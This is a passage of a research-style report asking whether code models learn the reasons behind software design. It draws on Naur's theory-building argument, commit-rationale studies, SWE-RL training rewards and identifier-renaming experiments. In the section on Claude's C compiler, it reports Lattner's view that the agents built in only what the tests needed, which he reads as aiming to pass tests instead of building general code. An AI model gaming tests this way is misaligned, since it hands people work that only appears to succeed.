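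Lattner also thinks that Claude effectively translated large parts of LLVM and the older compiler GCC into Rust. He calls language models "distribution followers" because they produce solutions near the centre of what people have already written, and he saw nothing novel in Claude's compiler. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a post by another experienced compiler writer, reports that searches for some of its comments found no match in existing code. Both can be true, since a translation can keep a design without the comments.

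The familiar architecture is poor evidence either way about whether the model learned the reasons behind it. Compiler writers separate a program's stages for good reasons, which also applied here, so an engineer who understood them and a model that knew only the usual layout would have produced much the same structure. The benchmark CodeTaste compares models' design choices with developers' across many projects, but a match there would be ambiguous for the same reason.

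The compiler's mistakes are more informative, and skybrian-links' *The Claude C compiler* (2026) reproduces several from the review. The optimizer rereads assembly text (a readable form of the processor's instructions) when it should work on the intermediate representation. The compiler also seems not to read the system's header files, which declare standard functions, and instead to have the parts its tests need built in. Lattner takes such choices as signs that the agents were trying to pass the tests rather than build general abstractions.

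But these mistakes depart from convention. LLVM optimizes its intermediate representation, and ordinary C compilers read header files. A model that merely followed the usual form would have followed both conventions, so the mistakes fit pressure from the tests better than "distribution following". They still count against the idea that the reasons for the usual design guided the agents.

Lattner expected the compiler to generalize poorly beyond its tests. John Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools that generate random C programs, tested this. In an earlier trial, the compiler had silently produced wrong code for 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr had OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex fix each bug as it was found. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 programs from each tool exposed no more bugs. The architecture could therefore work beyond its original tests, at least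 for the part of C that these tools cover.

Shape of Code found a weakness that fits the identifiability argument better. The compiler accepts many programs it should reject, such as those that declare the same variable twice in the same place. Shape of Code attributes this to training on source code that compiles, and so contains none of the errors a compiler has to report. In such code, the purpose of the checks makes no difference to what comes next. But the training data may well have included faulty programs too, since compilers' test collections contain programs with deliberate errors. The weakness could also come from Carlini's testing, much of which consisted of compiling working projects such as SQLite, where an agent gains nothing by rejecting bad code.

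The same post describes a compiler that contains code for an optimization that avoids computing the same value twice. In a few tests, the compiler did not perform the optimization. This seems like a literal case of form without function, although an ordinary bug would look the same.

### People follow conventions without knowing why, too

One reply is that human developers also learn by imitation. Lattner says he learned from GCC while building the C compiler Clang. Allamanis and colleagues say programmers are often unaware of a project's unwritten conventions, and those programmers can hardly know the reasons for them.

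Closely connected developers also seem to have similar naming habits. Tamura and Tsugawa built a network of about nine million GitHub users, linking two people if both had contributed code to the same repository. In five of the six programming languages studied, repositories had more similar naming styles when their owners were closer in the network. Colleagues may copy each other, choose to work with people who have similar habits, or share code. Tamura and Tsugawa did not examine whether anyone knew the reasons for the names.

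The reply does show that people can do good work out of habit. A new employee at the clinic could use the module for years without hearing about the auditor, and nobody would call that employee a bad programmer. A fair test would therefore give models and developers the same contrast cases, and include developers new to the project.

It doesn't show that models know the reasons. People can also go beyond habit when they need to. Karpathy advises anyone who wants to learn from nanochat to rebuild it without copying and pasting, because people find out what they don't understand when they build something. The clinic's new employee, faced with an import that would take all night, can ask a colleague why the rule exists. A coding agent can search the project's files and history, but it can find the reason there only if somebody wrote it down.

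## The view that the reasons are not in the code to be learned

According to a third view, programmers have always learned the reasons for a design by asking colleagues, because the most important reasons never get into the code or the documents. The clinic's new employee, for example, can ask a colleague why the database module exists. A language model trained on the code and documents would have nothing to learn those reasons from.

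The computer scientist Peter Naur put forward this view in a 1984 lecture, published as *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985). He thought that programmers' main product is their own knowledge of how a program handles the part of the world it was written for. He called this knowledge a theory of the program and regarded documentation as secondary.

### Two teams and a compiler

Naur's best-known evidence comes from two teams of compiler writers. Group A had written a compiler for a language L that worked very well. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly larger language, L + M, on a different computer, and decided to start from A's design. Under a contract, A gave B the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice.

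B worked out how to add M and sent the proposals to A for review. In several major cases, B had overlooked facilities that were already part of the compiler's structure and were discussed at length in its documentation. B instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. The members of A saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

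Other programmers later took over B's compiler without any help from A. About ten years on, a member of A learned that the original structure was still visible, but that all sorts of additions had made it ineffective.

A second case concerns a program of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for years. They relied on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any other documentation that would help. Other programmers, who worked at particular installations, had the documentation and full guidance but regularly ran into difficulties that the first group could easily clear up.

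These are anecdotes, some of them second-hand. Group B did build its compiler. Naur does not report how long the group had studied the code before making its proposals, so its members might have found the facilities themselves with more time. The decay over ten years is more striking, but programmers who understand a design well also patch it when they are in a hurry.

### What a theory of a program is

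Naur took his notion of a theory from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Someone who has a theory in this sense can do certain things well and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them. To have Newton's theory of mechanics, for example, you have to know that force equals mass times acceleration, and also see that this applies to pendulums and planets and recognise other things it applies to.

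According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that go beyond anything in the documents. The programmer can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, as when a clinic developer connects a log field with an auditor's question about who moved an appointment. The programmer can also justify why each part is the way it is. When somebody asks for a change, the programmer can see how it resembles what the program already does, and so where it belongs.

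This last ability matters most to Naur. There are usually many correct ways to make a change, and they may look equally good to someone who sees only the text and the program's behaviour, even though some extend the design naturally and others are patches. He argues that even describing a program with a word like "simple" means comparing it with other programs that would have done the same job, and those exist only in the programmer's understanding. In this report's terms, they are the rejected alternatives that belong to a rationale.

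Naur argues that programmers couldn't write all this down because nobody can state criteria for the kind of resemblance involved, any more than for the resemblance between two faces or two tunes. He also borrows an argument from Ryle. A rule can be followed well or badly, so if following it well meant following a second rule, following that one well would require a third, and so on for ever. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* explains, Ryle concluded that some intelligent behaviour does not come from consulting rules beforehand; for example, people were reasoning before Aristotle wrote down rules of reasoning.

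Naur says a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs. New programmers can take over a living program only by working closely with people who already have the theory, much as a student learns a musical instrument from a teacher. Naur calls it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documentation alone. He would rather discard a dead program's text and let the new team solve the problem afresh.

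### A tidier record than the events

Developers write down some of their reasons, though how many would have to be measured. What they write may also differ from what happened. *A Rational Design Process* (Parnas and Clements, 1986) argues that nobody derives a program step by step from its requirements, because customers don't know exactly what they want, developers discover awkward details halfway through and have to backtrack, and sometimes developers just want to try out a favourite idea.

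Parnas and Clements recommend that developers fake a rational design process by writing the documents it would have produced. When a later change makes a document wrong, they recommend rewriting it as if the change had been part of the original design. Mathematicians do much the same when they publish a polished proof instead of the one they first found.

A model trained on such documents may learn a justification that had nothing to do with the decision. Suppose a clinic developer built the database module because a previous employer had one, and the team realised a year later that it was a good place for the audit log. The rewritten document gives the audit log as the original reason. That is historically false, but it still leads to the right choice about the bulk import, because the audit log is the clinic's current reason for keeping the rule.

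Tidying does more harm when the team would never act on the stated reason. For example, the document might recommend the module because it keeps the database replaceable, which sounds professional, even though nobody intends to replace the database. A model that relied on this document would needlessly send two million appointments through the module all night.

Parnas and Clements, however, also recommended their own policy of recording every alternative they had considered and why they rejected it, so that a maintainer could look it up years later. These are the facts that finished code is least likely to show. (The Nemotron training set described earlier leaves some of them out, since it contains no rejected pull requests.) But Parnas and Clements also observed that people who document a project near its end tend to take the major decisions for granted and record small details they're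 afraid of forgetting.

### Reading the output of the work

Dave, who writes the website ratfactor.com, applies Naur's argument to language models in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back* (2025). Dave argues that programmers develop theories by doing the work, whereas models only "ingest the output of work", which can never be the theory itself. Dave calls it an illusion that a model can explain a program and answer questions about it. The essay concludes that models can replace programmers only if they can build theories in Ryle's sense or Naur is wrong about programming. Dave bets that neither is true.

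Reinforcement learning on programming tasks has weakened the claim that models don't do developers' work, because it is closer to doing that work than reading about it is. The work is still narrow, since a model trained against a test suite doesn't deal with the people a developer might, such as receptionists or auditors.

The charge of illusion is hard to reconcile with Ryle's views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he rejected the idea that some hidden extra ingredient distinguishes an intelligent performance from one that looks similar. In *The Concept of Mind*, having a theory means being prepared to use it in various ways, only some of which involve explaining. A student who can recite Euclid's theorems but can't solve new problems with them has not mastered them. By that standard, a model that explains the clinic's rule perfectly but writes the import the wrong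 way lacks the theory, while one that also gets the import right, along with enough other unfamiliar cases, has at least some of it. We can determine by experiment which kind of model we have.

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, agrees with Naur that the knowledge is the main product but thinks that coding agents can build some of it. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, he points to the agents' logs, in which they form, test and revise hypotheses about a system. He often races agents to find a bug, and sometimes they win. He refuses to believe that anyone can debug a million-line codebase without building a theory. He doesn't much care whether GPT-5.4, his example, has a "real" theory or a synthetic equivalent.

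He allows that agents may instead get changes right by matching the program to similar ones in their training data, or by building local theories that are good enough for one change but not for too many changes built on top of each other. He rejects about 80% of what agents give him because it doesn't agree with his picture of the system, and only about half of the rest gets into a pull request. These are one programmer's estimates for a way of working in which failed attempts matter little, but they suggest that the agents' theories are often wrong or too narrow.

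Goedecke thinks the bigger problem is that agents cannot keep a theory they have built, so they start from scratch in each session. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (Burke, 2026) explains that using a model does not normally change it. Any continuity comes from text that goes back into its context window, the text it can take into account at once. An agent can leave notes for the next session, but those notes are documentation, with all the limits that Naur attributed to documentation. Each new session therefore puts the agent in the same position as group B on its first day. Goedecke suggests letting agents update their own weights or giving them contexts long enough for weeks of work. Some researchers have agents learn from a project's commit history instead.

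In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* (2025), Edward Yang, who reviews code for PyTorch, gives an example of the knowledge that models lack. Models kept adding checks on a variable's type, although other parts of the system already guaranteed that type. Recognizing that such a check is unnecessary requires knowing about the guarantee, which may be nowhere near the check. But Yang also says that if he had only wanted to fix the code, he could have given his review comments directly to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. So in these cases a reviewer could state the missing knowledge in a few sentences, and the difficulty was that nobody had done so beforehand.

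### Whether a reader can rebuild the theory

Naur's argument has a gap, because a reader might learn to recognise a resemblance even if no document can state the criteria for it. People can't write down what makes a tune sound like Bach, but they learn to hear it by listening to a lot of Bach. Software recognises faces although no programmer gave it criteria for telling them apart. Language models also learn mostly from examples, so an argument about what rules can express doesn't show what the models can learn.

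Ryle also had more confidence than Naur that writing can convey a theory. In *The Concept of Mind*, he says that people who have a theory can deliver it in speech or in writing, perhaps with their reasons for rejecting rival answers, and that an intelligent recipient "comes himself to have the theory". Goedecke reads Ryle the same way in *In defense of not understanding your codebase* (2026), and calls Naur "dead wrong" about whether abandoned programs can be revived. He argues that large systems have too many quirks for anyone to rewrite them from scratch, and that companies revive abandoned ones all the time. He has taken over such codebases himself, starting with one path through the program and working outwards.

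Jani Hartikainen replied in CodeUtopia's *In defense of understanding the theory of the program* (2026) that Goedecke had misread Naur. Hartikainen takes Naur to mean that programmers cannot recover the *original* theory, because no text can represent all the thinking behind a program. They can still build a working theory of an unfamiliar codebase, and doing so is an ordinary part of the job. Naur's wording allows this reading. Just after "strictly impossible", Naur adds that revival is "at best costly" and may lead to a theory that differs from the original, which suggests that programmers can build a new one.

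Open-source projects offer some evidence on how often revival happens. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) looked at 1,932 popular GitHub projects and found 315 that had lost all their core developers. Of these, 128 (41%) attracted at least one new core developer. In roughly 50 of those 128 (41%), all the new core developers had joined after the old ones left. In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the study on 36,464 projects, including many less popular ones. About 90% had lost all their core developers at least once, and 27% of those attracted a new core developer.

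So revival is fairly common, and a project may fail to revive because nobody wants it any more. But the new developers often had somebody to ask. When Avelino and colleagues surveyed them about what had helped, 12 of the 29 who answered mentioned friendly and active owners or members, and only two mentioned clean, well-designed code. Neither study examined whether the newcomers kept to the original design. Survival in this sense doesn't show that they did, since Group B's compiler also survived for ten years.

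A theory that differs from the original is good enough for the question of what models learn if it gives the right answer where the possible reasons would lead to different decisions. Whether a reader can build one depends on what the developers left behind. Suppose the clinic's developers have all gone without recording why they built the module, and that the audit and the replaceable database are equally likely reasons. Code that fits both reasons equally well won't help a reader choose between them.

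But suppose every function in the module requires the staff number of the person making the change. Say that 80% of modules built for an audit have this requirement, and 10% of those built to keep a database replaceable. The odds are now 8 to 1 in favour of the audit, a probability of about 89%. Dominic Fox argues more generally in codepoetics' *Holding A Theory* that a program carries part of its theory as traces. Fox thinks language models lack a theory of the program they are working on but are "inhumanly good" at following such traces.

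Experience with other programs helps a reader interpret code. Naur himself writes that the quality of a programmer's theory of a program depends largely on familiarity with model solutions to typical problems. Language models have been trained on far more of these solutions than any programmer has read.

Naur's argument therefore doesn't rule out learning reasons from text in principle, except for reasons that have left no trace in it. It better supports the claim that text is often not enough in practice, as his compiler story illustrates. Group B overlooked facilities that were in the documentation. Fox infers that B had the information but could not tell which parts mattered, and thinks that better documentation could have led them to those parts. A model with the whole project in its context could fail in the same way.

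Some reasons leave no trace, and sometimes even the team doesn't know them. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, describes a student team that stalled in week eight because simple changes kept breaking things. Nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions, and they hadn't written the reasons down. Storey distinguishes the understanding people share from the goals, constraints and rationale they record for people and agents to consult. These are best recorded at the time of the decision, because recovering them later is difficult and sometimes impossible.

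### What the three views predict

Supporters of the three views have rarely stated them as predictions, but the views suggest different results. The last column below uses the practical version of Naur's claim. That version also implies that programmers new to a project should make the same mistakes as a model with the same files, while the original team should not.

| Test | Models absorb the reasons | Models learn only the form | The reasons are mostly not in the text |
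| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train on developers' written reasoning | Design choices improve | Explanations improve more than code does | Little improvement, because the record is incomplete and tidied |
| Replace the names in code | Small loss of performance | Large loss | No clear prediction |
| Give the model a project with an unusual rule | Follows it even where nearby code offers no example | Follows it only where there is an example to copy | Follows what the team wrote down and misses the rest |
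| Contrast case with the reason in the documents | Choice changes when the reason fails | Same choice both times | Right in simple cases, unreliable where it is unclear what the reason covers |
| Contrast case with the reason known only to the team | Better than chance if there are traces | Same choice both times | Near chance until someone explains the reason |

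## How much of developers' reasoning is written down, and what training on it does

The three views make different predictions about training a model on developers' written reasoning. How much a model could learn from it depends first on how much developers write down. They nearly always describe what a change does, but they give a reason only about half the time and seldom mention the alternatives they rejected.

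### How often developers give a reason

The most detailed count comes from Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*. They randomly chose 63 commits from five popular Java projects and collected the commit messages, bug reports, feature requests, pull requests, code reviews and code comments linked to them. Two annotators read 2,602 sentences and labelled any that gave part of the rationale. Only 253 did, or about 10%, and more than half of those stated the goal of the change.

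| Part of the rationale | Commits where any text gave it (of 63) | Commits where the commit message gave it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal of the change | 61 | 60 |
| Need for the change | 34 | 10 |
| Alternatives considered | 9 | 0 |
| Alternative selected | 4 | 0 |
| Constraints on the solution | 0 | 0 |

A stated goal can be little more than a description of the change. For example, one commit in OkHttp, a networking library, has the message "Dropping ALPN support" (ALPN lets two computers agree on a protocol). The developers dropped it because a bug in Android 4.4 could crash the program when several threads used ALPN at once. They explained this in two issues and in a comment on the class, and one of the issues also listed workarounds they considered. From the commit message alone, a model could learn only that they dropped the feature.

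So it matters a great deal which texts go into the training data, although comments inside the code added very little.

The sample is small and may understate or overstate how much of their reasoning developers write down. The researchers excluded unusually large changes, which are probably where developers discuss architecture most, and they did not look at chat or mailing lists. But popular projects with public reviews may document more than most. The sample contained no stated design constraints, though other researchers have extracted them from code reviews.

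Linux developers explain their decisions more. The project's guidelines ask contributors to give their reasons, and commit messages usually run to five or ten sentences. Dhaouadi and colleagues studied 404 messages from the part of Linux that kills a process when the computer runs out of memory. About a third of the 2,234 sentences contained both a decision and a reason for it, though the standard was generous, since a word like "fix" could count as both. The study also can't show how often Linux developers leave out their reasons, because the researchers assumed that the messages contained them.

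Even when developers write their reasons down, extracting them is difficult. Dhaouadi and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that each of 774 sentences contained a decision and a reason, and asked it to copy out both. It failed to find one or the other in 247 of them. A small neural network given the easier task of detecting whether a sentence contained a reason was 90% accurate on the Linux messages, but only 64% accurate on messages from five other projects, the same ones that Sun and colleagues later used. The labels for those projects followed a slightly different definition, and an earlier team had removed the names of files and functions from the messages. People also find this hard. The Linux labels combined the judgements of three people, who each missed between 24% and 31% of the sentences that the group counted as reasons.

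Newer models miss fewer relevant sentences but include too many irrelevant ones. The tool that Sun and colleagues built on OpenAI's o4-mini found 93.2% of the relevant sentences in 50 commits, but only 51.4% of its labels were correct.

### What reviewers leave unsaid

Code reviewers often request a change without defending it, even though they have to persuade someone to make it. Oliveira, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews*, read 2,401 review comments from 363 Java projects. More than 42% asked for changes that would make the code easier to understand. The researchers examined 385 of these requests closely, and only 50 gave understandability as the reason. Developers still accepted 83.9% of the suggestions, and very few were later reversed.

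The researchers inferred the reason for the other 335 from the comment, the code and the fix. A model might be able to do the same, which would support the view that models learn reasons that no one has stated.

But knowing that a reviewer wants readable code isn't enough to predict what the reviewer will ask for. To make code easier to read, a reviewer in one project asked for an `if` statement to become a ternary expression, a more compact way to choose between two values. A reviewer in another project asked for the opposite change, for the same reason. To predict these requests, a model has to learn which form each team finds readable, which is closer to adapting to a convention than to tracking the reason for it.

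Many review comments also make poor training examples. *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments* (2026) points out that some only coordinate work or ask for clarification, and others depend on project conventions that nobody could infer from the changed lines. In *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), curated comments improved the review comments that models wrote. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B also carried out requested changes more accurately when it had the curated versions, but this may simply be because clear requests are easier to follow, whether or not they include reasons.

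### Rewarding resemblance to the developer's patch

The most direct claim that training can recover developers' reasoning comes from Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, a project at Meta. They applied reinforcement learning to Llama 3.3 70B, using bug fixes from public pull requests. The model received a bug report and the full contents of the relevant files, wrote out its thoughts and then proposed edits. Its reward was

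R = −1, if the edits were in the wrong format;
R = similarity(model's patch, developer's patch), otherwise.

A standard Python tool computes the similarity by finding matching stretches of text in the two patches. The similarity equals 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both patches, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose that a clinic developer fixed a bug with a patch of 200 characters that calls `save_appointment`. The model makes 16 attempts at the same bug, each also 200 characters long. Eight call the module and match the developer's patch in 180 characters, so each earns 2 × 180/400 = 0.9. The other eight write directly to the database, match in 120 characters and earn 0.6. Training compares each attempt with the average of its group, here 0.75, so it makes the module call more likely and the direct write less likely, even if all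 16 attempts fix the bug. (If all 16 had called the module, training would have had no difference of this kind to work with.)

Wei and colleagues consider this preference for the developer's version a limitation because it may discourage the model from exploring other solutions that work equally well.

They also claim that their method lets models "autonomously recover a developer's reasoning processes". A matching patch doesn't show this, because the reward doesn't depend on the model's thoughts. The model would earn 0.9 for calling the module whether it had one of the clinic's possible reasons or was just copying the neighbouring functions. Only cases like the bulk import would distinguish these possibilities, and such cases are probably rare among bug fixes.

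The method made the model better at fixing bugs. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, with tests that determine whether a fix works. Given the right files and one attempt at each issue, the model fixed 34.8%. A version fine-tuned on artificial solutions based on the same pull requests fixed 29.6%. The original Llama fixed 5.4%, largely because only 12.2% of its edits were in the right format. The model trained with this method fixed 41.0% when it could generate 500 patches for each issue and use tests to choose among them.

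The model's score on one code-reasoning benchmark rose from 60.5 to 71.6. Its mathematics score rose from 63.2 to 73.7, but most of that gain came from following the answer format, and the original model already scored 70.9 with more lenient marking. Knowing why developers organise programs as they do would hardly help with a maths problem, so these results suggest that the model became better at solving problems in general.

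Others have had less success with textual similarity. In *Satori-SWE* (2025), a reward for matching text reduced syntax errors but did not improve the model's reasoning. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), textual similarity worked less well than a reward for which another language model judged whether the two patches had the same meaning, and similarity scores below 0.5 gave unreliable guidance. Textual similarity might still be better for learning a project's conventions, because a judge of meaning might give the clinic's module call and the direct write the same score.

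### Rewarding code that passes tests

Many developers of coding agents avoid the problem of comparing patches by rewarding only results. DeepSWE's reward, for example, depended on whether it completed each task, according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025).

Such a reward is the same for the module call and the direct write if both pass, but training can still change how often the model uses the module. Suppose the model again makes 16 attempts at a clinic task, this time with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. Eight attempts use the module and six of them pass. The other eight write directly and seven of them pass, one more than with the module, because direct writes are slightly simpler. The average rewards are 0.75 and 0.875, so on balance training favours direct writes, although nobody intended to discourage the module. If the module's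 functions had made errors less likely, training would have favoured the module instead.

So this kind of training supports conventions that help a model produce working code straight away, but not those that benefit an auditor or a maintainer later, unless a test checks for those benefits. If a test of the audit log were added, all eight direct writes would fail it.

A model also begins reinforcement learning with habits from earlier training, and these may survive. The algorithm that Wei and colleagues used, for instance, penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference version.

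In 2025 OpenAI stated that it had trained codex-1, the model behind its Codex coding agent, to match human style and pull-request preferences. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both emphasised training on preferences for their coding products. Such training rewards a model for following conventions that tests miss. But reviewers may prefer a patch because it looks familiar, and a model can learn to satisfy them without learning why the form is familiar. OpenAI's statement describes its aim, so it isn't evidence of whether codex-1 learned the reasons behind familiar forms or only the forms themselves.

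### What the discussion adds to the code

If developers' explanations teach models something that code does not, removing the explanations from the training data should make the models worse. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a partial version of this test in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*.

Clean-PR is a training dataset of about 2 million pull requests, selected from 16.4 million. It excludes the work of bots, changes that projects had not accepted, and changes that could not be reproduced exactly. Each document contains the title and description of the pull request, the text of any linked issues, the code before the change, the edits, and finally the reviewers' comments.

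The filters also removed much of what developers write about design. Zhu and colleagues kept only source code files, so no architecture decision records remain. They also excluded pull requests that changed more than five source files, which would rule out many changes to a program's overall structure. The average pull request in the final set has a description of about 60 words, two comments, and more than 1,000 lines of code.

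The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on this data and then fine-tuned it on about 75,000 examples of finding the right files, finding the right lines and writing a fix. It solved 30.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 17.6% with the fine-tuning alone. A similar amount of pull-request data prepared by an older method brought it to 20.4%. The training also raised the model's score when it worked as an agent, from 19.5% to 24.7%.

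For the ablation (a test in which researchers remove one ingredient to see what it contributes), they used only the Python data:

| Training data | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- |
| Linked issues included, edits as search-and-replace blocks | 27.8% |
| Linked issues left out, edits as search-and-replace blocks | 25.7% |
| Linked issues included, edits in the usual format with line numbers | 24.4% |

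Training on linked issues added 2.1 percentage points, or about ten solved problems out of 500. That could be partly luck, although the gain on a second set of 300 problems was similar. The format of the edits made a bigger difference. Since every SWE-bench problem starts with an issue, training on issues is also practice for the test. A model could score higher by learning how bug reports lead to fixes without learning anything about why developers choose one design over another.

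This ablation does not cover the reviewers' comments. They come after the edits in each document, so they can't help the model predict those edits.

In a separate experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Wei and colleagues formatted each pull request as a conversation, with the review comments in the user's turns and the commits in the assistant's. The model could learn from this how developers respond to an objection. But training did not score its predictions of the user's turns, so it was not rewarded for learning reasons that would help predict what reviewers would say. The model solved 31.0% of SWE-bench Verified, but without a comparison that leaves the comments out, we can't tell how much they contributed.

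*On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison for comments inside code. The researchers trained models with and without comments and tested each on code with and without them. Models trained with comments were two to three times as successful when the test code also had comments. When the test code had none, training with comments made little difference. The models had evidently learned to use the explanations in the code they were given, but had learned little from comments that helped them fix code without any.

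This study was about bug fixing, and the comments probably said more about what the code did than why, since Sun and colleagues found rationale in only 3 of 68 sets of inline comments. But if reasons work the same way as those comments, a note about the audit log in the clinic's own files would help a model more than thousands of similar notes in its training data.

### Having a model write the missing reasons

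Some model developers have tried to supply the missing reasoning. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, notes that pull requests record the history of a change but not the reasoning behind it. The models' developers gave another language model, Qwen3.5-397B, about 21 million pull requests, including the discussion and the finished edits. Qwen wrote a description of each task and the thoughts a developer might have had before each commit or file, and the resulting documents combine this generated text with the real code.

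When the discussion contains the reason for a piece of code, this method can put that reason before the code. A reviewer's remark about the audit log can come before the code it explains, so the new model can learn to use the remark when predicting that code.

When nobody wrote down the reason for a change, Qwen has to guess it. This could happen often, since Sun and colleagues found no stated need for 29 of their 63 changes. Qwen also has information about how the change turned out, like the developers whom Parnas and Clements advised to describe a tidier process than the real one. For the clinic's module, it might well guess that the team wanted to be able to replace the database, because textbooks often recommend such modules for that purpose. That guess would be reasonable for such modules in general but wrong for this one. Training on many such guesses could teach a model what Qwen has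 learned about why developers usually do things, but not the reasons the clinic's developers left unrecorded.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, tried to improve on the first guess. A language model simulated the writing of about 300,000 existing repositories, file by file, with a plan and thoughts before each step. The researchers then replaced the simulated code with the real code x and searched for the thoughts z that made it most probable:

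z* = arg max log p(x | z)

At each step, the model generated two alternative thoughts, and the researchers kept the better one if it made the real code easier to predict than the original thought did. They repeated this three times.

The researchers wanted models to learn why code was written as well as what it contains, but selecting thoughts by how much they raise the code's probability favours thoughts that state what the code will be. Suppose the next line calls `save_appointment`. The thought "I should call `save_appointment`" might raise the probability of that line to 0.99, while "the auditor needs a complete history" raises it only to 0.9. The search would keep the first thought, even though only the second gives a reason. The researchers' own example is similar. Before writing a file that imports an `add` function, the simulated programmer thinks that the file must import the `add`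 function.

The researchers trained three versions of Llama 3 8B on the same data except for 12%, which was the raw code, the simulated histories, or the histories after the search. On two benchmarks of understanding long texts, the searched histories beat raw code by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The researchers also report gains in coding and agent tasks. Plans alone could explain these gains, even if the model learned nothing from the reasons, because practice in deciding which file to write first is useful.

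To separate the two, one could train one model on changes with their recorded reasons and another on the same changes with the reasons swapped between similar changes and the plans left as they were. If the reasons matter, the first model should do better on contrast cases like the clinic's bulk import.

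## Whether models read a program's structure or its names

Researchers can also keep the training data the same and change the code that a trained model reads. Names are the easiest part to change. Renaming doesn't affect how a program runs, so a model that follows the program's steps can still work out what it does, while a model that relies mostly on names will do worse.

Renaming is a form of obfuscation, which means rewriting code so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. Companies often obfuscate programs before release to make them harder to copy. In the clinic's project, `save_appointment` might become `f3`. Every write would still go through `f3`, which would still require a staff number and add a line to a log that no other code edits. A careful reader could discover the rule from this, and might even guess that somebody wanted a permanent history, but the words "appointment"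 and "audit" would be gone.

If models have learned only surface form, renaming a program's identifiers should make them perform much worse. A small drop in performance would prove less, because a model can work out exactly what a program does without having learned why its developers built it that way.

### Swapped names in 2023

In an early test, reported in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) asked models to complete Python functions that came after a line such as `len, print = print, len`. This line swaps two built-in functions. From then on, `print` returns the length of its argument and `len` displays whatever it is given, so a function that displays the length of `x` has to call `len(print(x))`.

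The researchers took 1,000 functions from public projects and compared the probability each model gave to the original code, which the swap had made wrong, with the probability it gave to a corrected version. Every model tested this way preferred the wrong code every time, and in the GPT-3 and OPT families, the larger models preferred it more strongly. When the researchers showed chat models both versions and asked which was correct, GPT-4 chose the right one less than 4% of the time, and Anthropic's models did so 10% to 18% of the time.

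This is close to a contrast case because a single line determines which version is right, and that line almost never affected the models' output. But the wrong version matched the text of a real public function, so some models may have reproduced it from their training data. The result is also more than three years old.

### Summaries without names

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, ran a broader test on four models: GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Their starting point was a version of the dual-channel account. They replaced names in four ways:

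- placeholders, such as `class1` and `var2`
- look-alikes, such as long rows of the same character that differ only in length
- terms from an unrelated field, such as `adrenaline_fd`
- misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up

One example is a Python class that implements Minesweeper, a game in which the player uncovers squares on a grid while trying to avoid hidden mines. The original code contains names like `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`, and GPT-4o correctly described the game and how to win it. After the names were changed, GPT-4o described updates to a grid line by line and never identified the game.

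The researchers then asked all four models to summarise everyday Python classes from the ClassEval benchmark and solutions to programming contests from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. GPT-4o scored the summaries, including its own, on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100.

| Model | Classes, original names | Classes, renamed | Contest code, original names | Contest code, renamed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
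| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

Contest code depended less on names to convey its purpose. Its median variable name was about two characters long, compared with about eight in the classes, and a reader can often recognise a standard algorithm from its steps.

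Removing the names from ordinary software takes information away from any reader. If a clinic's code for cancelling an appointment has the same structure as a library's code for cancelling a loan, replacing the names makes the two programs identical, and nobody can tell which is which. A model's worse summary of the renamed code may therefore show only that the information it needed is gone.

The differences between the models are more informative. All four scored about the same on the original classes, but GPT-4o then lost almost 29 points and DeepSeek V3 only 11. They had the same renamed code to work from, so DeepSeek V3 seems to have got more out of the structure. (The judge may account for some of this. It might, for instance, have marked down a summary for sounding mechanical even when the description was accurate.)

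### Predicting what a program returns

Predicting a program's output is a better test, because renaming removes nothing that the reader needs. The answer depends only on the input and the steps. Yet in a first experiment by Le and colleagues, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on the classes and from 85.4% to 71.2% on the contest code. The paper doesn't say which model produced these figures, but it gives separate results for each model in a later experiment. These are the results for contest code, as percentages of outputs predicted correctly:

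| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Unrelated field | Misleading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
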